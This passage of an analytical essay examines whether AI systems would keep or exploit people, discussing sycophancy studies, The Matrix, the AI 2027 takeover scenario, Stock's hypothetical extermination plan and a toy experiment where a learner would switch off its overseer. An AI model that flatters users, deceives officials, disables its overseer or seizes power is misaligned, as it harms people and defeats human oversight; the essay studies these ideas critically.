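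Knowing the user had a larger effect. The team tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person asking. A matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. Agreement was also most common with users who didn't seem to welcome disagreement, at 34.2% without a profile, compared with 14.0% for the most open users. Rates without a profile ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models, and the profile added 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus but 21.4 for the much older GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic and newer models have since come out, so these are not rates for today's chatbots, but the low scores do show that training on human feedback doesn't have to produce sycophancy. In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026), the larger models in the Qwen 3 family were less sycophantic on medical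 questions than the small ones, although some earlier research had suggested that sycophancy grows with a model's size.

An agent that queries the same person every day can easily build a profile like the ones in these tests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers might withhold profiles for tasks that call for correcting the user, but the agent would then lose context that might improve its advice. Another option is to change how the model reasons. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found in *SWAY* that telling six models not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and sometimes backfired. Having the models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and they still responded to real evidence. This method takes extra reasoning for each answer and addresses only how a user's wording sways the model. If developers later train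 the same model on users' ratings, it can still be rewarded for swaying the user.

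## Matrix-style scenarios and what each one shows

In the most extreme versions of the worry, machines keep people, often deceived, to supply something. Writers have proposed at least four possibilities: energy, computation, observation and labour, and approval. Which parts of a person are useful depends on what the machines need. A person's mind would be useless to machines that needed only heat, but it might be the only useful part to machines that needed approval.

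### Bodies as batteries

In *The Matrix* (1999), machines grow people in pods and connect their brains to a simulation of the late twentieth century. The rebel leader Morpheus explains that humans had blackened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, so the machines turned to human bodies for energy. *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?* (Wheeler, 2017) quotes his claim that a body generates "over 25,000 BTUs of body heat", but Morpheus doesn't say over what period. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 7,900 BTUs, so generating that much heat would take about three days.

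Two thousand kilocalories a day is 8.4 million joules over 86,400 seconds, or about 97 watts. Ward, in *Science Behind the Fiction*, estimates that a 185-pound person lying still burns about 1,350 kilocalories a day, or 65 watts.

The machines gain nothing from this, because a body can't return more energy than it is fed. They would also lose most of the energy in turning the heat into electricity. Even a perfect engine running between a body at 37°C and a room at 20°C could convert only 5.5% of the heat (1 − 293/310, with the temperatures in kelvin). The 97 watts of food would therefore yield about 5 watts of electricity. A billion prisoners would supply about 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors, but they would eat 97 gigawatts' worth of food, which would have to be produced without sunlight. The machines in the film feed the dead to the living, but this can't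 recover the heat the dead gave off while alive.

Morpheus says the machines combine body heat with "a form of fusion", but then the fusion would supply the energy and the people would use some of it up. Ward points out that the machines would do better to burn the food than feed it to people.

The energy premise doesn't explain the deception either, because an unconscious body also gives off heat. The machines could have bred people who never woke up, or kept cows, which Wheeler notes do not rebel. Instead, they built a simulation to keep prisoners from fighting back, and had trouble getting it right. Agent Smith, one of the programs that police it, says "entire crops were lost" when people refused to accept the first version, a world without suffering.

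Wheeler tries to defend the premise with a law from the third film, under which the machines delete any program without a purpose. He suggests that if the law also covered prisoners, generating power would give them an official purpose, so machines that didn't want to kill them wouldn't have to. This is consistent with the films, but it means the machines keep people for some reason other than energy.

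### Brains as processors

Many fans believe the first script had a better explanation, in which the machines used human brains as computer processors, and that the studio replaced it for fear of confusing audiences. Game Rant reports that the Wachowskis, who wrote and directed the film, have said they first planned a neural network made of people, but it gives no source for this and calls the studio's supposed motive a rumour. Screen Rant quotes the directors as saying in a DVD commentary that they "originally had a different idea", but doesn't report what the idea was. The quotation is also hard to trace, because philosophers and film critics recorded the commentaries for the box set the article names.

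There is some evidence against the claim that the machines originally used people as processors. Qwipster's *The Matrix (1999)* (2001) describes an early draft in which robotic soldiers run short of energy, breed humans on farms and connect them to their power grid. Neo, the hero, is a teenage hacker in this draft. That fits Textual Variations' *A Deleted 'Matrix' Subplot Directly Contradicts Its Sequels*, which mentions a first draft from 1994 with Neo as a high-school student. Qwipster doesn't cite its sources, so the evidence isn't conclusive. But none of these accounts describes an actual draft in which the machines use people as processors.

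The idea does appear in "Goliath", a short story by Neil Gaiman. He wrote it for the film's website after reading the script, according to Dynamic Subspace's *Neil Gaiman's "Goliath"*. Barr, in *The Matrix*, an online guide for fans, dates the story to 1999 and says its narrator seems to believe that the people in the pods serve as memory chips for a worldwide computer. Gaiman may have invented this or taken it from the script he read. The films never adopted it, and the plot of the 2021 sequel depends on a power shortage that began when people were allowed to leave the simulation. People therefore still disagree about what the first script contained, though the little evidence available suggests that the machines used people as batteries.

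Using people for computation makes more sense than using them for energy. Conservation of energy is no objection, because a computer does useful work even though all its electricity ends up as heat. The brain may also be an energy-efficient computer. In the notes to *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the brain's capacity at roughly 10^15 operations per second and assume about the same peak speed for Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022. The chip draws up to 700 watts, so a person using 97 watts would be about seven times as efficient. Such estimates are very rough, however, and Barr cites one in which the brain is 100,000 times as efficient as a computer.

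The comparison also leaves out the resources needed to grow the food, maintain the pods and run a simulated world for everyone in them. Nobody knows how to load a program into a brain, and these brains would already be occupied with a simulated life.

The machines could get around that last problem by hiding their work in people's lives, as reCAPTCHA hid the digitising of old books in a test for website visitors. A simulation could do this on a larger scale by turning a problem the machines needed solved into somebody's office job. Deception would then be useful, although people also knowingly solve problems for pay. The idea fails if the machines can do the work more efficiently themselves, and software can now read most of the distorted text that once required human readers.

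### Hands and eyes for a factory

People act as sensors and actuators in AI 2027, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company and has two endings. In the "race" ending, China is only a few months behind, so the company and the US government keep going despite signs that their AI is pursuing its own goals.

By mid-2028 in this ending, an AI called Agent-5 advises much of the US government. It convinces the military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones with few regulations, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay. Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building factories, because its designs are generations ahead of existing ones.

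Workers wearing glasses save Agent-5 time, because it has the designs but not yet enough robots to carry them out. They can presumably show it the site as well as follow its instructions. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million new robots a month. In 2029 people realise they are obsolete. A few still earn money from the robot economy, for example by collecting old equipment to sell as scrap, while others go through the motions of their jobs or live on a generous basic income. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

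Unlike the people in the pods in *The Matrix*, the workers know that they are building factories, can resign, and are probably better paid than ever before. The AI deceives people about what the factories are ultimately for, and its main targets are the officials who could stop the project. Of the three tests for mere use, the workers pass only the one about refusing. They don't know the AI's real purpose, and nothing they report could change it.

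This scenario is more plausible than the first two because small versions of its main parts already exist. Luna, the AI shop manager, has directed painters by phone. Earlier in the scenario, the company pays people to record themselves doing long tasks and uses the recordings to train its AI, much as RentAHuman now pays people to film their chores. In their notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the company pays the equivalent of 20,000 full-time workers $100 an hour, or $4 billion a year.

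The speed is much more doubtful. The scenario has factories converting to robot production about five times as fast as American industry converted to war production in the 1940s, and presents this as a reasonable but very uncertain guess. If the conversion took decades, the AI would depend on its workers for longer, and people would have more time to discover what it was doing. Whether machines would still need people after the conversion is a separate question.

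### Creatures that approve

In the race ending, datacentres and laboratories cover the Earth's surface in about 2035. "Bioengineered human-like creatures", which are to humans what corgis are to wolves, sit in something like offices all day, looking at readouts of what is going on and excitedly approving of it.

Agent-5's task was to make the world safe for its predecessor, Agent-4, and the creatures satisfy some of Agent-4's drives. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe these drives in their notes as a confused mixture, mostly aimed at doing more of what Agent-4 often did in training, such as research, coding and impressing automated evaluation systems. Training can teach a system to win approval without deserving it. In this scene, training ended long ago, but the system still pursues approval that no longer affects anything.

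The AI wouldn't need to lie to these creatures. It could show them completely accurate readouts, because it has designed their wants so that they approve of everything they see. In *The Matrix*, by contrast, the machines have to control what people believe because they can't control what people want.

The scene is possible, but its details have little support. Agent-4's drive has to be specific enough that a program printing "approved" wouldn't satisfy it, yet loose enough that a sort of lapdog would do instead of a person. The notes mention only automated evaluators among the things Agent-4 learned to impress, so the program seems the more natural outcome. Kokotajlo and Lifland also find it quite plausible that a system like Agent-4 would care somewhat about human well-being and preferences, in which case the race ending might go quite differently.

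The philosopher Nick Bostrom described related cases in *Superintelligence* (2014), which he called *perverse instantiation*. An AI whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. If its programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles directly, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. An AI whose goal is to make people happy puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom says that the AI may well know nobody wanted this, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

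In Bostrom's cases somebody chose the goal and described it badly. Nobody in *AI 2027* chose to give the AI a drive for approval, so that scenario is harder to prevent by careful wording. Bostrom's goals are about "us", which gives the AI a reason to keep the original people alive, however badly it treats them. Agent-4's drive isn't about anyone in particular, so the AI can kill humanity and breed a substitute to satisfy it.

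### If the people are content

A Matrix might keep most of its prisoners happy, and it would then be harder to say what is wrong with it than with paralysing people's faces. Robert Nozick raised this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with his *experience machine*. The machine could make you feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You could choose two years of experiences in advance, then come out briefly to choose the next two. While inside, you would think it was all real.

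Nozick expected people to refuse, and suggested three reasons. We want to do things, not only experience doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and there is no good answer to what someone floating in a tank is like. The machine would also confine us to a reality made by people, with no contact with anything deeper. If he is right, something besides experience matters to us, and contented prisoners could still be missing it.

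Hedonists hold that a life is good for someone to the extent that it is pleasant. They reply that refusing the machine shows what people want, which may differ from what is good for them. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that we come to want real friends and real achievements because pursuing them usually makes us happy, and that we keep wanting them even in an imaginary case where pursuing them no longer does. People may also refuse because they expect the machine to break down or because they prefer the life they already have.

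Felipe De Brigard tested the last explanation in 2010 by reversing the choice. He told students to imagine that they had been living in an experience machine by mistake and asked whether they wanted to leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. When he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% stayed, and when he said they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% stayed.

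If contact with reality outweighed everything else for people, nearly everyone would have left. Even the promise of a fortune didn't persuade most people to leave, which suggests that they were attached to the lives they knew. But status quo bias, the preference for things as they are, can't be the whole explanation, because about half of those who knew nothing about their real lives still wanted to go back to them.

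Dan Weijers found a similar pattern in 2014. In a version of Nozick's original choice, 84% of people rejected the machine, but 55% picked it when choosing for a stranger who had already spent time both in a machine and outside it. So much of the resistance seems to come from something other than a considered view about reality. Both experiments make it risky to base the case against a contented Matrix on the feeling that nobody would choose it. Neither proves hedonism, since a majority can be wrong about what makes a life good.

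One can also object that the prisoners in *The Matrix* never agreed to live in the simulation, whereas people in Nozick's machine agreed to enter and come out every two years to reconsider. Cypher, a rebel who betrays his friends in return for a comfortable life in the simulation, does choose it. But he also asks to remember nothing, so he apparently expects that knowing the truth would spoil it for him. A hedonist can still object that the machines could end the prisoners' happiness whenever it stopped being useful, and that the prisoners couldn't foresee or prevent this.

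In one respect the prisoners are better off than someone in Nozick's machine, because they share their simulation and their friends are real people. David Chalmers goes further in an essay from one of the philosophy collections listed in SF Encyclopedia's *Matrix, The*, arguing that most everyday beliefs inside such a simulation would be true. A table there would be a real table, ultimately made of computation instead of whatever physicists expected. Even if he is right, the prisoners are still badly wrong about who controls their world and what they are there for.

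The creatures in *AI 2027* are a harder case because they may be perfectly happy and needn't believe anything false. Part of what is wrong is that the AI killed almost everyone else before it bred them. Even if it hadn't, one could still object that their approval doesn't count as consent, because the AI bred them to approve and would have carried on with its plans whether or not they did. Kleingeld makes the same point about a dictator whose prisoner happens to agree to an experiment. A strict hedonist would have to say that the creatures themselves are doing well, but I doubt that many people could accept this as a full assessment of the scenario.

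### Possibility and probability

A story can show that something is possible if each step could follow from the one before. The scenario in which machines use people for energy fails this test on physics alone. The factory scene passes, since it needs only better robots and a much more capable AI. It therefore rules out the argument that an AI without a body could never build anything.

Stories can also separate deception, which looks like the central danger in *The Matrix*, from other dangers that people tend to confuse with it. The factory workers know what they do all day and still lose their influence, and the approving creatures might not be deceived at all. Telling people the truth would therefore not be enough to protect them.

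Even a carefully written scenario can't show how likely its events are. Each added detail makes the scenario more vivid but less likely, because more things have to happen in a particular way. Even professional forecasters tend to overlook this. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of them how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave higher estimates, although the break alone must be at least as likely as the break together with an invasion.

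*AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it still calls its scenario one of many possible futures. It considers its forecast up to 2026 much better grounded than the later part, which includes both the factories and the creatures. Its timeline followed roughly what it judged the single most likely date at publication, though its median estimates were somewhat later. It also includes a second, more hopeful ending based on roughly the same premises.

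## Whether need, curiosity or care would protect people

The factory workers in *AI 2027* are well paid for as long as the AI is short of robots. Many people find a general version of this idea reassuring: machines will need us, so they will have to look after us. The argument has three premises:

1. A capable AI system will need something that people provide.
2. It will have no cheaper way of getting it.
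3. Needing people will lead it to treat them well.

The first condition is true of some agents now, since they pay people to run errands and ask users for facts the agents can't find. But all three conditions have to stay true for as long as the AI exists, and the second and third are doubtful even for a shorter time.

### From Butler to Vinge

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, made an early version of the argument in a letter to a local newspaper in June 1863, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*. He predicted that machines would one day rule the earth and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. He thought this might be an improvement. People treat their animals kindly on the whole, he wrote, and machines would have the same reason to be kind, because they would need people to build, feed and repair them.

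Butler also suggested that machines would need people only until they could reproduce. He thought that was very remote, although he noted that machines already helped to make other machines. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant, because the letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine.

The argument has had few careful defenders since. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in a wide variety of fields. A draft of the survey had a category called "They Will Need Us" with only two sources, one of them Butler. An online request for more drew some suggestions and a complaint that citing such an old text made the position look like a straw man.

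One reply cited two reasons that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge reportedly gave in an interview. The first was that dependencies are very hard to remove completely. A programmer who deletes an apparently useless file may find that something else relied on it, and an AI that got rid of people might discover too late what they had been doing for it. This is a good reason for an AI to be careful, but it could learn what depends on people gradually, by replacing them in one task at a time and seeing what breaks.

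Vinge's second reason was that people are a backup. If all the machines failed, people would eventually build them again. In an online forum essay, a writer using the name A. Nobody develops a similar idea, in which an AI keeps humans as caretakers and a last line of defence. The writer considers this only a slim chance of survival.

People kept as this kind of backup would have to know how to make chips and run power stations without help from AI. This gives the AI a reason to preserve human skills, which most versions of the argument don't. However, it wouldn't need eight billion people, and might make do with a small colony or stored records. People who can rebuild one AI can also build a rival to it, which makes them dangerous to the AI.

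### Cheaper than people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the second premise. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book, argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. On the book's website, in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they reply that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. In chess, a human working with an AI now plays worse than the AI alone, and doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI by itself. If a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design AI minds that differ from one another more than people do and use less energy.

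Chess and diagnosis favour the machine because it already has the position on the board or the patient's file. An agent that needs to know how high a river is must first get a measurement, and a resident with a phone may be the cheapest sensor available. Suppose she charges $5 for a photograph and a gauge costs $500 to install. The agent should pay her for ten readings, but it should buy the gauge if it needs a reading every day for a year. People therefore have the advantage in rare and scattered tasks that don't justify a special device, though a cheap general-purpose robot would remove that advantage too.

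Economists reply more generally that people can gain from trade even with a partner who is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 parts or inspect 10 sites, while a person can make 1 part or inspect 1 site. The machine gives up 10 parts for each inspection it does, while the person gives up only 1, so the person has a *comparative advantage* in inspecting. If the machine gives the person 5 parts for an inspection, both of them gain.

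This shows that people could still find work, but not that the work would keep them alive. Suppose the land and energy that support a person for an hour could run another machine for 15 minutes, long enough to make 25 parts. If an hour of inspection by the person adds only 10 parts, a system that controlled the land and energy would get more parts by using them to run machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy make a similar point with an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. All of them could have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage wouldn't have paid for their feed.

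The survey also covers the economist Robin Hanson's view that people could be safe without being useful. Retired people no longer produce anything, yet younger people don't band together to take their savings. If AI systems had good reasons of their own to uphold the law, humanity could retire in the same way and live on its property. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that AI systems might not have those reasons once people had very little power. Even AI systems that respected everyone's property could talk people into a series of bad trades.

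### Bees, hens and servants

Supporters of the third premise can point to bees. People could wipe out bees but have good reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops. Mutual benefit can even restrain predators. Zoologists have seen gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among them, although the wolves could easily eat their young. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because rodents are easier to catch when the monkeys are around.

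Farm animals show that being needed does not guarantee kind treatment. People need hens for eggs, and there are far more hens than there would be otherwise, but farmers have kept many of them in cages too small for them to spread their wings. Butler's claim about kindness was perhaps easier to believe in 1863, when applied to sheep on open pasture.

Need leads to good treatment when bad treatment would reduce the supply, and only in ways that affect the supply. The wolves need the monkeys' tolerance to get their rodents, but a farmer can cage a hen and still get eggs. People used as sensors have some protection that hens lack, because an angry resident can ignore a question about the river or lie, and an agent may not be able to tell that she is lying. But the agent can also pay her, deceive her or ask someone else. RentAHuman has far more profiles than jobs, so its clients need workers without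 needing any particular worker.

People may also provide what machines need without asking for anything in return, as the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), an extract from his book on AI. He imagines an AI deciding that making people its minions would be easier than getting rid of them. It would have them build power stations, make chips, mine rare earths and put AI in charge of their weapons, while they believed that the AI was serving them. Stock jokes that people are already doing these things, willingly and quite cheaply.

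His example, meant to show that an AI would have little reason to exterminate people, supports the first premise but counts against the third. If people will build datacentres whatever the machines do, then needing datacentres gives the machines no reason to treat people well. Calling this service to machines is also misleading, since companies build datacentres to make money and governments want to stay ahead of their rivals. Those motives could keep the work going even if many people came to dislike the results.

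### Before and after capable robots

Stock then describes how an AI could get rid of people if it wanted to, although he doesn't expect this to happen. It would wait a hundred years while people connected it to everything and built robots to run the factories. Then it would switch itself off without warning. Power, water and transport would stop, and 95% of people would die within months. Eventually the AI would switch itself back on and hunt down the survivors.

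This plan works only if robots can restart and maintain everything without human help. An AI that tried it too early would lose the people it needs for repairs. A self-interested AI therefore has a reason to keep at least some people alive and working until capable robots exist, after which that reason mostly disappears.

The change could come suddenly. If machines do their share of a job almost instantly, nearly all the time goes on the human share. Cutting that share from 50% of the job to 25% makes the whole job twice as fast, while cutting it from 50% to 1% makes it 50 times as fast. Sotala and Yampolskiy use this kind of reasoning about the development of AI itself (they give the second figure as 99 times, which seems too high). They worry that early progress would look slow and give a false impression of safety. People might likewise feel indispensable until shortly before they are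 no longer needed.

While AI systems need people, people can use that need to bargain, but only if they coordinate. If one nurse stops answering, the agent can ask her colleague, but if the whole ward stops, the hospital has to change the system. Good treatment during this period would also be weak evidence of how an AI would treat people later, because an AI that planned to drop them eventually would have the same reason to treat them well for now as one that liked them.

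A machine could need people for longer if it needed information about what they want. A machine built to serve people's goals would still have to learn those goals from them, however good its robots were. But then people would be relying on its designers to have given it that purpose.

Horses did not die out when cars and tractors replaced them. But their numbers have fallen by more than 80% from a peak around 1910, Yudkowsky and Soares write in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* on the book's website. They say the remaining horses survive mostly because people like them. They conclude that humanity would likewise survive a superintelligence only if it needed people or cared about them, and they don't expect people to remain useful to it.

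### Interesting enough to keep

Elon Musk has suggested that a superintelligence would keep people because they are interesting. When he launched his company xAI in 2023, he said that a maximally curious and truthful AI was probably the safest kind, because "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). In his view, people are more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together. He also thought this approach was better than programming a morality into an AI, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

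The blogger Scott Alexander sympathised with that motive but rejected the plan in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, but the flies rarely fare well as a result. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity happy and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might scan everyone and run low-resource simulations instead. Once it had learned what it wanted to know about people, it could move on to something else.

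Human researchers are curious too, and universities still need ethics boards to protect the people those researchers study. An AI could also seek the truth without telling it to people. Psychologists sometimes deceive volunteers because people behave differently when they know what an experiment is about, and a truth-seeking AI could have the same reason to keep people in a simulated world like the one in The Matrix.

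In Musk's favour, some kinds of curiosity require leaving things alone. A biologist who studies wild chimpanzees wants them to live as they would without her, and she may fight to protect their forest. An AI that was curious about how free societies develop would have a similar reason to let one continue. But this would protect people only if the AI was curious about that in particular and stayed curious about it.

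Alexander doubted that anyone could build in such a specific curiosity. Developers train an AI by rewarding behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals produce the same behaviour in training. If the AI ended up seeking complexity as information theory measures it, it might prefer random noise to people, because random letters carry about 4.7 bits of information each and letters in English text only about one. He also pointed out that people can tell an AI trained to follow orders to stop if it starts dissecting them, which wouldn't work on an AI that only follows its curiosity.

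In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on their website, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI may not be curious in the human sense, just as chess programs win without feeling any determination to win. If a superintelligence did want interesting minds to study, they expect it could make more interesting ones than ours. It might preserve humanity as a historical record, but it could do this by storing brains or a digital file.

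They are more certain than anyone can be about what a superintelligence would find interesting, and the chess comparison shows only that curiosity isn't necessary, not that it is unlikely. Even so, Musk's argument depends on an AI that stays curious about free human lives in particular, and nobody knows how to train one.

### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposes giving AI systems something like maternal instincts so that they care about people for their own sake. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that capable systems would soon try to stay alive and gain more control, whatever their purpose, and that people wouldn't be able to dominate them. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather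 of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

This avoids the main weakness of the argument from need, since parents look after babies who do nothing useful for them. Hinton also answers the worry that an AI could rewrite its own code. In Tenerife in October 2026, he said that a mother may wish she could sleep while her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer (ABC Color, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, 2026). An AI that really cared about people would want to go on caring. This is plausible once the care exists, but it doesn't explain how to create it. At a talk in Toronto, Hinton called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far" (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*).

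Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of one that LeCun had promoted for years. He wants to build systems that can act only to achieve set objectives and only within hard-wired guardrails, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. The guardrails would include empathy, submission to humans, and simple rules such as not running people over. LeCun thinks these would do for machines what instincts do for animals. But submission is nearly the opposite of what Hinton has in mind, since he doesn't expect people to remain in charge.

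Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, objects that the world needs governance and accountability from AI, not a dated view of motherhood. Some of this criticism is about the metaphor, and Hinton's proposal would survive if he talked about parents or nurses instead. The point about accountability is harder to answer, because someone harmed by a company's AI needs a way to complain and get the harm put right, however caring the AI may be.

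*Recreating the caring drive*, a forum post, proposes looking for training data and a training objective that reliably produce a caring drive in an AI, which researchers could then study and reuse. The post argues that raising an AI like a child would not be enough to make it friendly. Caring drives are possible, since evolution produced parents who care for their young, but that took a very long time and some parents still neglect their children.

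### A machine that brings water

Hinton said in November 2025 that work on his proposal had "not really" begun. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tried it in a tiny simulated world. One neural network, the "mother", trains another, the "child". People in this world sometimes ask for water, and the child must bring it within two steps. The child can also earn points by doing a task of its own. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the child must replace it before serving anyone.

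Balogh proves that a child will learn nothing about harm if neither its reward nor its inputs depend on what counts as harm. In that case, swapping the labels, so that neglecting people counts as good and helping them as bad, does not change the behaviour the child learns. Care therefore has to come from some signal about what happens to people.

Adding a penalty for harm isn't enough. The child gets 3 points in thanks for serving someone. If it loses c points for leaving them thirsty, it will still leave them thirsty when its own task is worth more than 3 + c points. A penalty of 1,000 points therefore fails when the task is worth more than 1,003. If care is just one quantity the child weighs against others, a large enough reward can outweigh it.

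Balogh's solution is to veto harmful actions. The child learns to score each action by the worst harm it would have to accept, now or later, if it took that action. The program then removes the actions that score too badly, and the child chooses the one it prefers from the rest. If every action involves serious harm, only the least harmful ones remain. The score has to include later harm because ignoring a request for one step does no immediate harm but can leave too little time to replace poisoned water. Networks with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, whereas a child without it left someone thirsty about once every three steps.

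The veto can still go wrong if the child learns its scores from an unreliable source, such as a voice that always says everything is fine. Once that voice supplies 37.5% of the lessons, by weight, the child's scores start to permit leaving people thirsty, and at 50% they permit poisoning them. When Balogh let the child switch the mother off during training, calculations showed that it would do so if its own task earned it more than about 3.7 points, compared with 3 points of thanks for helping.

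These results are precise, but they describe a very simple world. Balogh supplied the definition of harm and a fixed list of 27 situations that the child had to tell apart, and didn't test a child more capable than its mother. Balogh also didn't test Hinton's main hope, that a caring system would not want to stop caring, and has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep its veto. The veto holds because the program protects it from the child's own learning, so it is closer to LeCun's guardrails than to an instinct.

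### Care without a say

Even if Hinton's proposal worked, people could be looked after without having control. A baby can get its mother out of bed by crying, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and whom it meets. A commenter on the forum post *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* suggests that housecats are the best example of a weaker creature managing a stronger one, partly by exploiting human parental instincts. Cats do well out of this arrangement, but their owners, usually out of affection, also have them neutered, often keep them indoors and decide when to have them put down.

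*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the writer Brian Christian's view that human enfeeblement could result from a distorted kind of care, in which AI spoils people and makes them passive. According to the paper, good caregiving aims to produce people who can care for others and take a meaningful part in life. By that standard, an AI that met every request perfectly could still be a bad caregiver. In Balogh's water world, for example, the child does equally well whether or not anyone learns to fetch their own water.

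Parents normally expect their children to grow up, make their own decisions and perhaps look after them one day, but Hinton's version has no such stage. According to BetaKit, one of his slides in Toronto said AI should want people to be happy and to realise "their full but rather limited potential". If AI remains far more capable than people, this may be the most a caring AI can offer. But it could still leave people free to make decisions it would have made differently, as parents do with adult children.

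## Rules on attention, consent, disclosure and liability

A hospital can limit what AI agents may ask its nurses without waiting for an AI that cares about them, and legislators can make some of those limits compulsory. Bhatt proposes sensing budgets and logs of every query that agents put to people. People whom agents model would get notice and an opt-out, and hired workers would get minimum pay and a right of refusal. Bhatt also proposes liability for developers and, in some cases, a return to unaided human judgement.

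His example of the senior nurse is a good test of these ideas. A hospital's agent asks her about a consultant's workload, although she isn't its user. Suppose she replies "one more, probably" and the agent assigns the consultant another complex case.

### Counting the questions

Bhatt wants every agent to record whom it asked, what it asked and what it did with the answer, in a form that auditors can check like financial records. The record of what the agent did with the answer would be the most useful to the nurse, because she could find out afterwards that her reply had settled a referral and whether the agent had also added it to a profile of the consultant. An auditor who combined the logs of all the hospital's agents could see whether one nurse was getting most of the questions.

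But the same logs would record how quickly each nurse replies and how often she says yes, which is the kind of profile Bhatt objects to. He also warns that people may stop reporting inconvenient facts when they know a system is monitoring them. A nurse might hesitate to write that the consultant is exhausted if her name will stay beside the remark for years. The hospital could reduce this problem by replacing names with codes and letting only auditors match the codes to names.

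A sensing budget would cap an agent's queries, for instance at a fixed number per hour. Bhatt points out that software services already limit how often other programs can call them. The service that receives the requests usually counts them, and the hospital could do the same. Many agents could still overload one nurse even if each had its own cap, so she needs a limit on the total number of questions she receives. The hospital's messaging system could hold back any question after the tenth in her shift, whichever agent sent it, though it couldn't stop an outside agent from calling her personal phone.

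An agent that has reached its cap on questions still has a referral to place. It may guess from the rota, which wrongly shows the consultant as free because nobody has recorded that he is covering for a sick colleague. Or it may ask someone outside the cap, such as his wife. A cap that applied only to the agent's own user would encourage this by leaving only bystanders to ask, so the cap has to include everyone. The agent also needs an instruction to stop and hand over the referral when it reaches the cap, which helps only if the person who takes over has time to deal with it.

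The number of questions is also a poor measure of the attention they take. "Is bed 12 free?" takes a few seconds to answer, while "How is the ward coping?" might take 20 minutes. A short question while the nurse is measuring out drugs can do more harm than a long one at a quiet desk. A limit on the number of questions will tempt designers to pack several into one message. A limit in minutes would be harder to get around, but somebody would have to estimate them, because the delay before a reply includes everything else the nurse was doing.

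The hospital could instead set a minimum value that an answer must have before the agent may ask for it, as in the theory of when to ask. Suppose the agent has two questions for the nurse on a quiet day and twelve on a bad day. Under a cap of five, it can ask both on the quiet day even if one is trivial, and it can't ask a sixth on the bad day even if a patient is in danger. With a minimum value, it drops trivial questions on both days, but it can still ask the nurse all twelve on the bad day if they all meet the minimum.

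The economist Martin Weitzman analysed a similar choice between a price and a cap in 1974, and his result is now a standard argument about pollution. When a regulator is unsure what cutting back will cost, a cap tends to work better if the harm from each extra unit rises more steeply than the cost of avoiding it. Otherwise a price tends to work better. While a nurse has time to spare, each extra question does her about the same harm, but once she is fully occupied, every further question takes time from a patient. So it probably makes sense to use a price for ordinary questions and add a cap near the point where she can't keep up, with an exemption for emergencies.

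It also matters whether anyone receives the price. If it is only a number in the agent's calculation, the nurse gets fewer questions but no compensation for the ones she answers. If the hospital pays her for each reply, she has a reason to answer quickly instead of carefully. Paying the ward, which could spend the money on extra staff, would partly avoid both problems.

### Telling people who is asking

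The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives the nurse a right to know when a request comes from software. Article 50 requires the provider of a system that interacts directly with people to design it so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU delayed other parts of the Act that summer but not this one, according to the law firm Cobalt.

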